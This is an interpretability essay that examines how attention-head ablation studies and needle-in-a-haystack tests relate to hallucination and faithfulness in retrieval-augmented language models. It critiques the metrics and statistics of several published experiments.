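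| Length of the output | A few words or a sentence | A short answer | Often a paragraph or more |
| Omissions | Lower the score | Count as wrong | Usually ignored |
| Additions | Usually ignored | Usually ignored | Count as hallucinations |
| Source of the label | String comparison | String comparison | Human judgment |

Faithfulness tests record what a model adds to the source, which needle tests usually let pass. Their annotators ignore what the model leaves out, which is the main error needle tests record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that omissions may matter for some tasks, but they do not score them.

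A model could therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other without any change in its ability to find information. If it answered every RAGTruth question by saying that the passages were insufficient, it would produce no hallucinations, but it would score zero on a needle test by answering the same way. This could mislead researchers who remove attention heads, because a model that became more evasive as a result might get a better faithfulness score.

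Some newer synthetic tests are closer to realistic use in some respects. *U-NIAH* (2025) plants 3, 7 or 15 needles instead of one, so a model has to collect several pieces of information. Summary of a Haystack, described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), goes further by requiring models to summarize information spread across many documents. The systems tested scored more than 10 points below the human score of 56%, even when given a signal for which documents were relevant.

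RAGTruth's question-answering task uses everyday questions with only three short passages to search, yet 29% of the responses contained a hallucination. Most of the errors were additions, which a model can make even when it finds every relevant sentence, and a needle test would not detect them. *Q-RAG* (2025), which trains a search component for long documents, defends simple needle tests on the grounds that a substantial part of real-world use comes down to finding one piece of information. That is plausible for a question about the notice period in a contract, but everyday questions like RAGTruth's are also part of real-world use.

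### An invented example

Suppose a local newspaper prints this notice:

> The Harwick ferry will stop running on Sundays from 3 May because of low passenger numbers. A replacement bus will leave the harbour at 9:40.

A model summarizes the notice in three sentences. Counting how many of each sentence's words occur in the notice gives a literal-copy score. If each word is one token and the whole notice is the needle, this count is the maximum number of tokens any head could get credit for under Wu and colleagues' rule.

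| Sentence in the summary | Words that occur in the notice | Annotator's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday sailings are ending because too few people travel. | 0 of 9 | Supported |
| A replacement bus will leave the harbour at 9:40. | 9 of 9 | Supported |
| The Harwick ferry will return on Sundays from September. | 7 of 9 | Baseless addition |

The first sentence is accurate, but no head can get credit for any of its words, because even "Sunday" differs from "Sundays". The third sentence is the only hallucination, yet the literal-copy score ranks it far above the faithful paraphrase because most of its words are in the notice. Copying heads might be working correctly when they supply "Harwick" and "ferry", while its error is in "return" and "September".

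If an experimenter used the bus sentence as the needle, the summary would receive full marks, with no penalty for the claim about September. If the question were about the date of the change, the summary would fail because it leaves out 3 May, an omission that a faithfulness annotator would not record.

### Needle scores and other scores across models

Although the tests measure different things, needle scores might still predict performance on realistic tasks if models that do well on one usually do well on the other. Yen and colleagues tested this on 35 instruction-tuned models with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

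The original needle test correlated with each realistic task at 0.8 or lower. RULER, a broader set of synthetic tests, did little better, with all correlations below 0.85. These figures are upper limits, and a correlation near 0.8 would still be fairly strong. Whether it is useful depends on which models are being compared.

The main problem is that most models scored either almost 100% or almost zero on the needle test. It can separate models that cannot handle the length from those that can, but it says little about differences among those that can. The scores of five models at 128,000 tokens show this:

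| Model | Needle test | RAG | Citations | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100 | 70.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 56.2 | 7.5 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 2.9 | 27.0 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100 | 57.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 43.6 | 46.4 |

Four of the models have perfect needle scores, but GPT-4o's summarization score is more than twice Jamba's. Scores differ even more on the citation task, in which a model writes a long answer and names the passages that support each sentence. Gemini has by far the lowest needle score but the best results for RAG and summarization. It scored 91.0 on harder recall tests at the same length, so its low needle score probably comes from a peculiarity of that test rather than an inability to find information.

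Databricks also found that models can handle a long input without using it well. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, Databricks ran more than 2,000 experiments on 13 models, and RAG performance usually improved with more documents, but only up to a point. Llama-3.1-405B's performance began to decline at around 32,000 tokens, while the two smaller Llama-3.1 models above still had perfect needle scores at four times that length.

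When Yen and colleagues surrounded the needle with similar but irrelevant ones, scores spread out between 0 and 100% and corresponded better to scores on realistic tasks. The best predictors were RAG questions, in which every passage is related to the question and the model has to pick out the one that answers it. Scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, were almost linearly related to scores on questions about whole novels. The needle test therefore seems to be a weak predictor partly because the needle is easy to tell from the surrounding text.

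These correlations are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. The RAG score in *HELMET* measures whether the output contains the right answer, so, like a needle score, it is unaffected by anything else the model adds. The summarization score compares claims with a reference summary, so a model can lose points for including a true detail from the source that the reference leaves out. The citation task is closer to a faithfulness test because it checks whether the cited passages support the answer. Its scores correlate poorly with those of most other categories, but models can also lose points for failing to follow the citation format.

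Researchers also can't tell from correlations between scores whether two tasks depend on the same attention heads. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at many tasks, so scores could rise together even if the tasks used different heads. Two tasks could also rely on the same heads but correlate weakly because nearly every model has a perfect score on one of them. To find out, researchers have to remove the heads from a single model and measure its performance on both tasks.

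## Removing the same heads during question answering and summarization

After their needle tests, Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads while a model answered questions about news articles. They wanted to imitate a common use of long-context models, in which someone uploads a research paper or financial report and asks about a specific point. They chose articles too recent for the model to know and had GPT-4 write a question and answer from a paragraph in each. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 then answered the questions with all its heads active and with some of them masked.

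F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Masking retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random other heads had no significant effect. The retrieval heads evidently matter for this task, but the text of the paper does not match either percentage to a number of heads, so it is unclear how many a model can lose before its answers suffer.

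This test is more realistic than a needle test because the answer is part of the article's original text. However, each question comes from a single paragraph, and a model can often answer it by quoting a few words. The result is evidence that the needle findings extend to looking up a fact in a real document, but it is much weaker evidence that they extend to summarization.

### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

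Wu and colleagues also masked heads during three reasoning tests: MMLU, MuSiQue (whose questions each require several facts), and GSM8K (a set of math word problems). They prompted the model either to give only the answer or to write out its reasoning first, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting.

Masking either kind of head made little difference with answer-only prompts, but masking retrieval heads reduced performance significantly with step-by-step prompts. The model typically erred by overlooking information in the question and reasoning from something it had made up. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks, whereas each reasoning step has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps.

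This explanation is plausible for MMLU but not for GSM8K, since the numbers in a word problem are in the prompt no matter how the model answers. A model of this size rarely solves such problems without writing out the steps, so its accuracy without them may have been too low to fall much when the heads were removed.

Gema and colleagues ran a more informative version of the MuSiQue test in their *DeCoRe* experiments, testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Needle heads" are the heads that scored highest on needle tests.

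| MuSiQue | No heads masked | 10 needle heads | 10 random heads | 100 needle heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, direct answer | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| No passages, step by step | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Passages, direct answer | 58.8 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| Passages, step by step | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 23.3 | 44.8 |

When the model had passages, removing ten needle heads lowered its score by about 7 points on direct answers and 10 on step-by-step answers. Without passages, the needle heads mattered no more than random ones, even if the model reasoned step by step. The heads therefore seem to matter mainly because the model has to use supplied text, and reasoning seems to add to that need. Wu and colleagues found no such loss on direct answers, but they don't specify whether the model had the MuSiQue passages.

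When given passages, the intact model scored 11 points higher with reasoning. With 60 needle heads masked, it scored lower when it reasoned (41.8%) than when it answered directly (46.0%). Masking random heads caused this reversal only at 90 heads. A likely reason is that reasoning requires the model to find several things in the passages, and an early mistake carries over into later steps.

### Masking up to 100 heads

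Gema and colleagues ranked the heads by the same retrieval score as Wu and colleagues. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top head scored 0.94 and the tenth 0.44. Scores fell below the usual threshold of 0.1 just before the fiftieth head, but the researchers masked up to 100 heads to avoid missing any. They repeated the random-head control and report the standard deviation, shown after ± below.

| Test | No heads masked | 10 needle heads | 10 random heads | 50 needle heads | 50 random heads | 100 needle heads | 100 random heads |
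|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 ± 0.2 | 44.8 | 57.2 ± 5.6 | 39.0 | 54.7 ± 5.3 |
| NQ-Open, with passage | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 62.5 | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 56.6 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| XSum, factKB | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 | 26.0 | 32.3 ± 14.7 | 17.1 | 28.5 ± 9.3 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.1 ± 0.2 | 20.1 | 19.6 ± 0.2 | 19.5 | 17.1 ± 1.2 |
| IFEval | 70.2 | 62.7 | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 ± 2.0 | 47.5 | 48.9 ± 8.0 |
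| MemoTrap | 64.4 | 65.9 | 65.2 ± 2.6 | 67.1 | 64.8 ± 3.8 | 57.0 | 72.0 ± 4.3 |
| NQ-Open, no passage | 29.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 ± 0.1 | 27.9 | 26.6 ± 1.1 | 26.3 | 24.0 ± 1.8 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 ± 0.0 | 54.3 | 53.2 ± 1.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 ± 5.2 |

The clearest effect is on NQ-Swap, where the model has to follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Masking ten needle heads lowered the score by almost 18 points, and masking another 90 lowered it by less than 4 more. Masking ten random heads made no difference. On questions without a passage, masking the same ten needle heads lowered the score by less than a point, so the model had not become worse at answering questions in general. Masking 100 needle heads lowered the score on these memory questions less than masking 100 random heads did.

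The loss was much smaller on NQ-Open, where the passages are unaltered. Memory can explain some of the difference, because the model answers 29% of these questions correctly without a passage. As a rough estimate, suppose that masking ten heads makes the model fail to read the passage in an extra 17.7% of questions, which matches the loss on NQ-Swap. If memory supplies the answer in 29% of those cases, the NQ-Open score should fall by 0.71 × 17.7, or about 12.6 points, but it fell by only 5.4.

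This estimate is very uncertain because the two datasets may not be equally hard to read. Another possible explanation is that the masked model can still read many altered passages but now gives its memory more weight. In that case, NQ-Swap would exaggerate how much a model needs these heads when the document and the model's memory agree. The score doesn't show whether this is happening because it counts every answer without the substituted name as wrong, whether the model answered from memory, copied the wrong words or declined to answer.

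IFEval contains no source documents and tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Masking ten needle heads still lowers the score by 7.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten random heads. The model may use needle heads to attend to the instructions as well as to documents. If so, a masked model could write a worse summary because it fails to retrieve what the user asked for, even if it can still retrieve text from the article.

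MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with something it has memorized. Masking up to 50 needle heads did not lower accuracy, and masking 100 random heads, a tenth of the total, raised it by more than 7 points. Random masking may have raised accuracy by also weakening the memorized response. Since removing random heads can raise accuracy, a higher score after ablation is not good evidence that the removed heads were harmful.

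### Summaries compared with recall

Gema and colleagues did not run needle tests on their masked models, so comparing XSum with needle recall requires results from other models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, recall fell sharply as they masked the top heads, while masking random heads did little damage. The factKB score for XSum also fell almost continuously, from 47.6 to 17.1, as more needle heads were masked, but the share of the loss specific to those heads differed from that in needle recall.

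Masking 50 needle heads lowered factKB by 21.6 points, while masking 50 random heads lowered it by 15.4 on average. The difference of about 6 points is less than half the standard deviation of the random results, so some random sets must have done about as much damage as the needle heads, or more. The evidence is stronger at ten heads, where the losses were 11.1 and 3.1 points, a gap of 8 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. On NQ-Swap, the corresponding gap was 18.5 points, and the random results hardly varied.

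The top ten heads accounted for 82% of the total fall on NQ-Swap but only 36% of the fall in factKB. Masking the second fifty heads reduced factKB by another 9 points, even though those heads rarely copied anything in needle tests. They may do something else that summaries need, or masking so many heads may have made the model worse in general.

Gema and colleagues see the factKB results as a sign that retrieval heads are critical for factual consistency in summaries. They report that the correlation between the factKB score and the number of masked heads is −0.93 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random heads. They argue that the results for random heads vary more, which suggests that retrieval heads are more important. However, this variance also makes the average effect of masking random heads uncertain, so it is harder to establish a difference.

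Correlation also measures damage poorly because it reflects how closely the results follow a straight line, not how steeply they fall. On NQ-Swap, the correlation is −0.64 for needle heads and −0.94 for random heads, although removing the needle heads did far more harm. As Gema and colleagues note, the needle-head correlation is weaker because most of the loss came with the first ten heads and the curve was nearly flat after that.

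ROUGE-L stayed close to 20 with up to 100 needle heads masked, so the summaries still resembled their references about as much as before, but their factKB scores showed much less consistency with the articles. The model may still have written normal summaries on the right subject but got names and figures wrong, or it may have added more unsupported claims. A person would have to read the summaries to tell which happened.

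Gema and colleagues' second set of ablation tables reports results for their decoding method, which steers the intact model away from what the masked model would write. On XSum, the method raised the factKB score from 47.6 to 66.1 with 90 needle heads masked and to 59.0 with 90 random heads masked, so masking random heads was enough for much of the gain. On NQ-Swap, the method raised the score from 60.6 to 66.1 with ten needle heads masked but lowered it slightly with ten random heads masked. Both sets of tables suggest that the top needle heads play a strong and specific role in short answers from a conflicting passage, and a weaker and less specific one in summaries.

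### Zeroing, averaging and scrambling

Gema and colleagues disabled each head by setting its output to zero. Mean ablation would remove something different, and so would scrambling the head's attention pattern without blocking its output.

Let $o_i$ be a head's output at position $i$, and split it into its average over many texts, $\mu$, and whatever is particular to this position, $d_i$:

$$o_i = \mu + d_i$$

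Zeroing a head removes both its average output and $d_i$, which contains the information about this particular document, while mean ablation removes only $d_i$. Removing the averages of 100 heads may disrupt later layers even if those heads carried nothing relevant. This could explain some of the damage from removing random heads on XSum.

Scrambling shuffles the head's attention weights among the positions in the text. With $\pi$ as the shuffled order, the output becomes

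$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i\pi(j)}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The OV circuit still works, so the head still produces its usual kind of output, but it reads from the wrong positions. For a copying head, this can do more harm than removing it.

Suppose again that a head adds 4 to the logit of "sandwich" when the model is about to recite the planted sentence. Zeroing the head removes those 4 points and divides the odds of "sandwich" against "bridge" by about 55. Mean ablation has much the same effect if the head's average output favours neither word. Now suppose scrambling moves the head's attention to "bridge" elsewhere in the text, and the head copies that word just as strongly. "Sandwich" loses 4 and "bridge" gains 4, so the odds fall by a factor of almost 3,000. Scrambling could therefore produce wrong extractions that neither zeroing nor mean ablation would.

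Comparing the methods on the same heads would help to interpret the XSum results. If zeroing random heads lowered the factKB score but fixing their outputs at the average did not, much of the apparent general damage would be an artefact of zeroing. If both methods lowered the score when applied to needle heads, the case that these heads have a specific role in summarization would be stronger.

Masking heads also damages the model's general writing ability, especially when many are masked. Masking 100 needle heads lowered BERTScore on XSum from 67.2 to 62.5, and masking 100 random heads lowered it to 61.6. Both masks lowered IFEval scores by more than 20 points. A model this impaired may write unfaithful summaries for many reasons. The damage should be smaller with ten or twenty heads masked, although none of the scores measures fluency by itself. With 20 heads masked, factKB was 34.9 for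 needle heads and 40.8 ± 6.0 for random heads, a gap of about one standard deviation.

### From damage to a role

Even a specific loss of performance after removing a head wouldn't show what the head does. It could supply the missing fact, keep track of the question, or maintain some general state that other components need. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines this problem in heads that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters need for arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. It doesn't test retrieval heads, but the reasoning applies to any head that researchers identify through ablation.

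Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Ablation reversal:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's task.

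A head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. For example, Quirke found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal made correct answers to clock-time problems about 6.5 times less probable. The largest effect on any other kind of problem was a factor of about 1.6. A classifier could identify the kind of problem from these heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%.

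Despite this evidence, the head seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add times. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the answer to the addition problem became about 3.4 times more probable. But in a control where the output came from another prompt with the same computation as the target, the corresponding increase was slightly larger, at about 3.8 times.

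None of the heads Quirke tested this way produced a clean transfer. The tests covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and they don't rule out such a role for every head. In positive controls, similar methods recovered a known task signal when the prompt left the task open, and one of three small models trained for the purpose had a signal that could override the prompt. No positive control showed that the method would detect such a signal in the full-sized models' attention heads when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

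The evidence from Gema and colleagues meets the first step of this standard for NQ-Swap. The top needle heads are necessary for much of the model's accuracy on that dataset, and the random-head and memory controls make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. Showing that these heads carry the answer from the passage to the output would require more evidence.

A transfer test for retrieval heads could use two copies of the ferry notice, one with 3 May and one with 10 May. The model would summarize the first copy while the experimenter inserted the heads' outputs from the second. If the summary changed to 10 May, and outputs from a differently worded notice with 3 May did not cause the same change, the heads would probably be carrying the date. Zeroing the heads can't show this, because accuracy could also fall if they only helped the model recognize that it needs a date.

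Restoring a removed head's output at different positions would also help show when the head contributes. If it copies a date while the model is writing, restoring its output during the answer should repair most of the damage. If it prepares information while the model reads the prompt, as the gather heads in dictionary lookups do, restoring its output at the prompt positions should do so instead.

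### Heads that change from token to token

A fixed list of heads has another limitation, which is that different heads may copy different words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies Wu and colleagues' criterion separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads were copying at each step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The researchers compare sets of heads by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

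$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sets of heads active at consecutive tokens had an average similarity of 0.28. If 13 heads were active at each step, five or six of them were the same. The active heads changed less in Llama-2-13B, where the similarity was 0.50.

The similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it fell to 0.124 when the researchers lengthened the list to 100. They conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads, but that doesn't follow, because adding heads to the list increases the denominator of the similarity. If a list of 100 contained all 13 active heads, the similarity would be 0.13 (13/100), the maximum possible. The measured value is close to this maximum, so the longer list must have contained nearly all of the active heads at a typical step. In the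 other four models, the similarity was also at least 89% of the maximum.

By the same arithmetic, the top 20 heads include eight or nine of the 13 active at a typical step. Masking them would therefore leave several heads still copying, but masking the top 100 would leave very few, at least during needle tests. Gema and colleagues masked up to 100 heads in a closely related model, so masking too few heads probably doesn't explain the weak difference between masking needle heads and random heads on XSum, unless writing a summary activates heads that needle tests do not.

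### Masking the heads in use at each step

The researchers also tested whether the heads in use at each step matter more than those on the fixed list. They ran their models normally, identified the heads that were copying the next token, masked them, and generated that token again. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen from the fixed list or at random. The needle was a sentence giving a "magic word", a random string of letters and digits that no model could have seen in training.

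In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the active heads made the model fail almost every needle test. Masking heads from the fixed list or at random did far less damage. The researchers call the active heads irreplaceable, but the comparison favors these heads in two ways. First, they are chosen using the word the model is about to write, so the mask always removes heads that are reading that word. Second, the number of active heads varies, with a standard deviation of almost 8. When 25 heads are copying, masking the active heads removes all 25, while the fixed mask still removes about 13.

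The scoring also magnifies any loss, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. If the magic word had 20 tokens and the model copied each correctly 95% of the time, it would reproduce the full string only 36% of the time. This affects every condition, but it means a model with accuracy near zero may still have some ability to copy.

In a related experiment on how other heads compensate, the researchers masked a growing number of the active heads and looked for heads that began copying only afterward. They counted how many of these replacements at each step of an answer belonged to the top 20 of the fixed list. With at least five heads masked, the step with the most had between 4.5 and 7 on average. Even with these replacements, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 active heads were masked.

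For a test that involves more than copying, the researchers turned to HotpotQA. The answer to one of its questions may not repeat the words of the relevant facts, so they used a broader score, the share of a head's attention that goes to those facts:

$$S = \frac{\text{attention to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention to the whole context}}$$

The calculation leaves out attention sinks and the most recent tokens. Like the usual definition of retrieval heads, this one is behavioural, but it doesn't require a head to attend to the word that the model writes. Masking the heads with high scores at each step again did far more damage than masking an equal number of fixed or random heads. The heads that matter thus also change from step to step on questions that require two facts, although heads that attend to a fact do not necessarily pass it on.

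### Choosing passages with changing heads

The researchers then tested whether the changing heads are useful in practice. They adapted a form of RAG in which the model first writes a draft without access to the context. When a check finds a likely hallucination in the draft, the attention of five heads determines which parts of the context to reveal, and the model rewrites the text. In the dynamic version, a small neural network predicts from the model's internal state which heads to use. The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference.

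| Model | Dynamic heads | Fixed heads | Random heads, fixed set | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 | 42.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Dynamic heads were clearly better only in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better. The researchers suggest this may be because each head in a smaller model has to perform several tasks. In Llama-2-13B, even random heads did almost as well as either list.

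The advantage of dynamic heads in Llama-3.1-8B also depended on using exactly five heads. With ten, dynamic heads scored 28.6%, fixed heads 28.0%, and a fixed set of random heads 27.6%. With twenty, dynamic heads led fixed heads by one point. The researchers explain that forcing the system to use more heads than it needs adds noise. But if 13 heads are active at an average step, it is odd that using ten would add so much noise. The experiment is modest evidence that tracking the active heads can help locate a passage, and it doesn't show which heads the model needs to write a faithful answer.

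### A fixed list and a long output

A summary can contain a hundred words or more, and different heads may copy names and figures at different points in it. If a fixed mask leaves four or five heads copying at each step, the model may still get most details right. A small drop in performance after masking 20 heads would then be poor evidence that summaries don't depend on copying.

Longer outputs can also make a small loss look large. Suppose a summary makes ten factual claims and masking lowers the chance that each is correct from 99% to 95%. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is correct falls from 90% to 60%. On a question with a one-word answer, the same change would lower accuracy by only 4 points. Comparing losses on XSum and NQ-Swap therefore requires a score for individual claims, which Gema and colleagues' tests don't include.

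Tracking heads token by token does not help with paraphrases, because a mask based on the copying criterion would remove no heads for a fully reworded sentence like the first one in the ferry summary. The broader attention score used for HotpotQA could identify some heads, but it requires the experimenter to mark the relevant facts in advance, and a summary may draw on facts from anywhere in its source. The researchers tested only needle tasks and HotpotQA, and they list summarization among the uses where their findings still need to be checked.

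## Copying heads in human-annotated hallucinations

In *ReDeEP*, Sun and colleagues started with responses that human annotators had labelled as truthful or hallucinated, and compared what happened inside the model in the two groups. Ablation studies instead start with a set of heads and look for the errors that follow when those heads are ablated. Most of the *ReDeEP* analysis uses Llama-2-7B-chat and the training split of RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues identified copying heads using the weight-based definition, not needle tests.

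Researchers hypothesized that a model hallucinates when its attention heads contribute too little from the documents or its feed-forward networks contribute too much from memory. They designed a separate score to measure each contribution.

### The external context score

Every head gets a score at every token of the response. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most. Call this set $I$.
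2. Average the vectors at those positions after the model's last layer.
3. Compare this average with the last-layer vector at the current position, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

For head $h$ in layer $l$ at position $n$, with $L$ as the last layer, the score is

$$E^{l,h}_n = \frac{e \cdot x^L_n}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x^L_n \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{j \in I} x^L_j$$

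The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Unlike the retrieval score, this score can count a paraphrase. If a head attends to "stop running on Sundays" while the model writes "Sunday sailings are ending", the words differ but the vectors may be similar.

However, the head affects the score only by selecting tokens. The vectors come from the end of the whole model, so the score doesn't measure what the head's OV circuit writes. In a document of 500 tokens, each head selects 50, and two heads that focus on different sentences can still have similar averages. The total attention a head gives the document doesn't affect the selection either, since the top tenth of tokens is chosen whether that total is 90% or 1%.

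A low score is also ambiguous, because it may be a result of the hallucination rather than its cause. Suppose a model's summary of the ferry notice adds that the service will return in September. The notice doesn't mention a return, so even a head that reads the most relevant words may get a low score.

### The parametric knowledge score

The second score is for feed-forward networks and uses the *logit lens*, a technique that applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if it stopped at that point. Sun and colleagues calculate these probabilities just before a feed-forward network ($p$) and just after it ($q$), and measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

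$$P^l_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is zero if the network changes nothing and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If there are only two candidate words and the network changes their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the score is about 0.10.

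The score's name is based on earlier research suggesting that feed-forward networks store facts. But the formula measures any change a network makes to the prediction, so the score also rises when a network strengthens a word the heads have just copied from the document or corrects a word ending. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are only proxies.

To support this one, they removed single feed-forward networks from Llama-2-7B and measured the model's bias toward its own knowledge on three question-answering datasets. On SQuAD, removing the network in layer 16 reduced the bias from 5.1% to 2.2%. This is evidence that the networks contribute parametric knowledge, but not that the divergence measures how much they contribute.

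### Estimating copying from the trace

Sun and colleagues then ask whether the heads most closely related to hallucination are copying heads. The usual method requires the eigenvalues of $M$, the table of a head's effects on token logits. Computing them for Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes a lot of computation, so they use two shortcuts.

The first is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues but doesn't guarantee it. A matrix with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has a trace of 7, although three of the four are negative.

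The second is the Gershgorin circle theorem, which limits where the eigenvalues can be. Each row of the matrix defines a disc centred on its diagonal entry $a_{ii}$, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row:

$$|z - a_{ii}| \le \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}|$$

Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1), the first disc covers 0.5 to 5.5 on the number line and the second covers −2.5 to 0.5. The eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, are both positive, but the discs alone are not enough to show this. With 32,000 tokens, each radius is the sum of 31,999 entries, so the discs are probably too wide to help much in determining the eigenvalues' signs.

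Sun and colleagues collect the boundary points of all the discs and count the outliers, rather than using the discs to determine signs directly. They rank the heads twice, once from the fewest outliers to the most and once from the largest absolute trace to the smallest. The copying score is based on the sum of the two ranks.

Both the preprint and the conference version of *ReDeEP* describe ranking heads by the absolute value of the trace, so a head with a trace of −100 would rank as high as one with a trace of 100. This is a problem because a strongly negative trace means that tokens tend to lower their own logits, as they do in the copy-suppression head of McDougall and colleagues. If the calculations follow the description, the list of copying heads may include some that do the opposite of copying. The effect would be small if nearly all the traces of large magnitude were positive, but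 Sun and colleagues do not report the signs.

### Comparing truthful and hallucinated responses

In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Most heads' scores also correlated negatively with the hallucination label. Feed-forward networks in the later layers, by contrast, had higher parametric knowledge scores when the model hallucinated.

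A head's copying score correlated at 0.41 with the size of its gap between truthful and hallucinated responses, and at 0.46 with how strongly its context score predicted the label. Copying heads are therefore more closely related to hallucination than other heads on average, but the copying score accounts for only about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads on these two measures (the squared correlations).

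The same gap appears in 98% of heads, which is odd because many heads do nothing related to copying, and a measure of each head's contribution should distinguish them from heads that copy. The scores probably share a large component, which is the overall similarity between the response and the document. If so, the 1,006 results are closer to one observation than to 1,006 independent ones.

The mix of tasks in RAGTruth could produce some of this similarity. Llama-2-7B hallucinated much more often in its data-to-text overviews than in its answers or news summaries. If each task contributes the same number of responses, overviews make up 47% of the hallucinated responses but only 12% of the truthful ones. An overview is prose written from a database record full of brackets and field names, so its vectors may differ from those of its source even when every statement is correct. Nearly every head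 would then score higher on truthful responses even if its behaviour had nothing to do with hallucination. Comparing truthful and hallucinated responses within each task would settle this, but Sun and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They also compared hallucinated responses with truthful ones to questions that the model could answer without documents. The truthful group had higher context scores and lower parametric scores. But truthful responses have higher context scores anyway, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of already knowing the answer. That would require comparing truthful responses to questions the model could answer from memory with truthful responses to questions it could not.

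### Adding noise to 32 copying heads

To test for a causal role, Sun and colleagues disrupted the attention of the 32 heads with the highest copying scores. They replaced each head's attention scores with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and applied the softmax function as usual. For the control, they did the same to the nearest other head in the same layer, which is stricter than drawing random heads from the whole model.

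The outcome measure was the change in negative log-likelihood on truthful responses. Negative log-likelihood is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. If it rises by 0.3 per token, the typical token has become about 26% less probable. Noise in the copying heads raised it significantly more than noise in the control heads. In a parallel test, multiplying the output of five later feed-forward networks by ten also had a larger effect than doing the same to networks in neighbouring layers.

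Sun and colleagues conclude that copying heads have a significant causal relationship with hallucinations. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model needs normal attention in these heads to assign high probability to truthful responses. There are many possible truthful responses, so after the intervention the model might assign less probability to "Sunday sailings are ending" but more to "The ferry will no longer run on Sundays", which is also faithful. The intervention might also have made the model worse at predicting text in general. Measuring the same change on hallucinated responses would help test this. If their likelihood fell just as much, the heads would matter for writing in general rather than specifically for faithfulness.

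The noise itself may also exaggerate the difference. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it gives each token about 0.1% of the attention on average, and the largest weight is usually only 1% or 2%. The head therefore outputs a blurred average of the whole prompt, even at positions where it would normally attend to the first token and output almost nothing. Heads with a large absolute trace tend to affect logits strongly, so their blurred output could do more harm than that of the control heads, whether or not they had been attending to anything useful. Mean ablation would remove the information without adding this disturbance.

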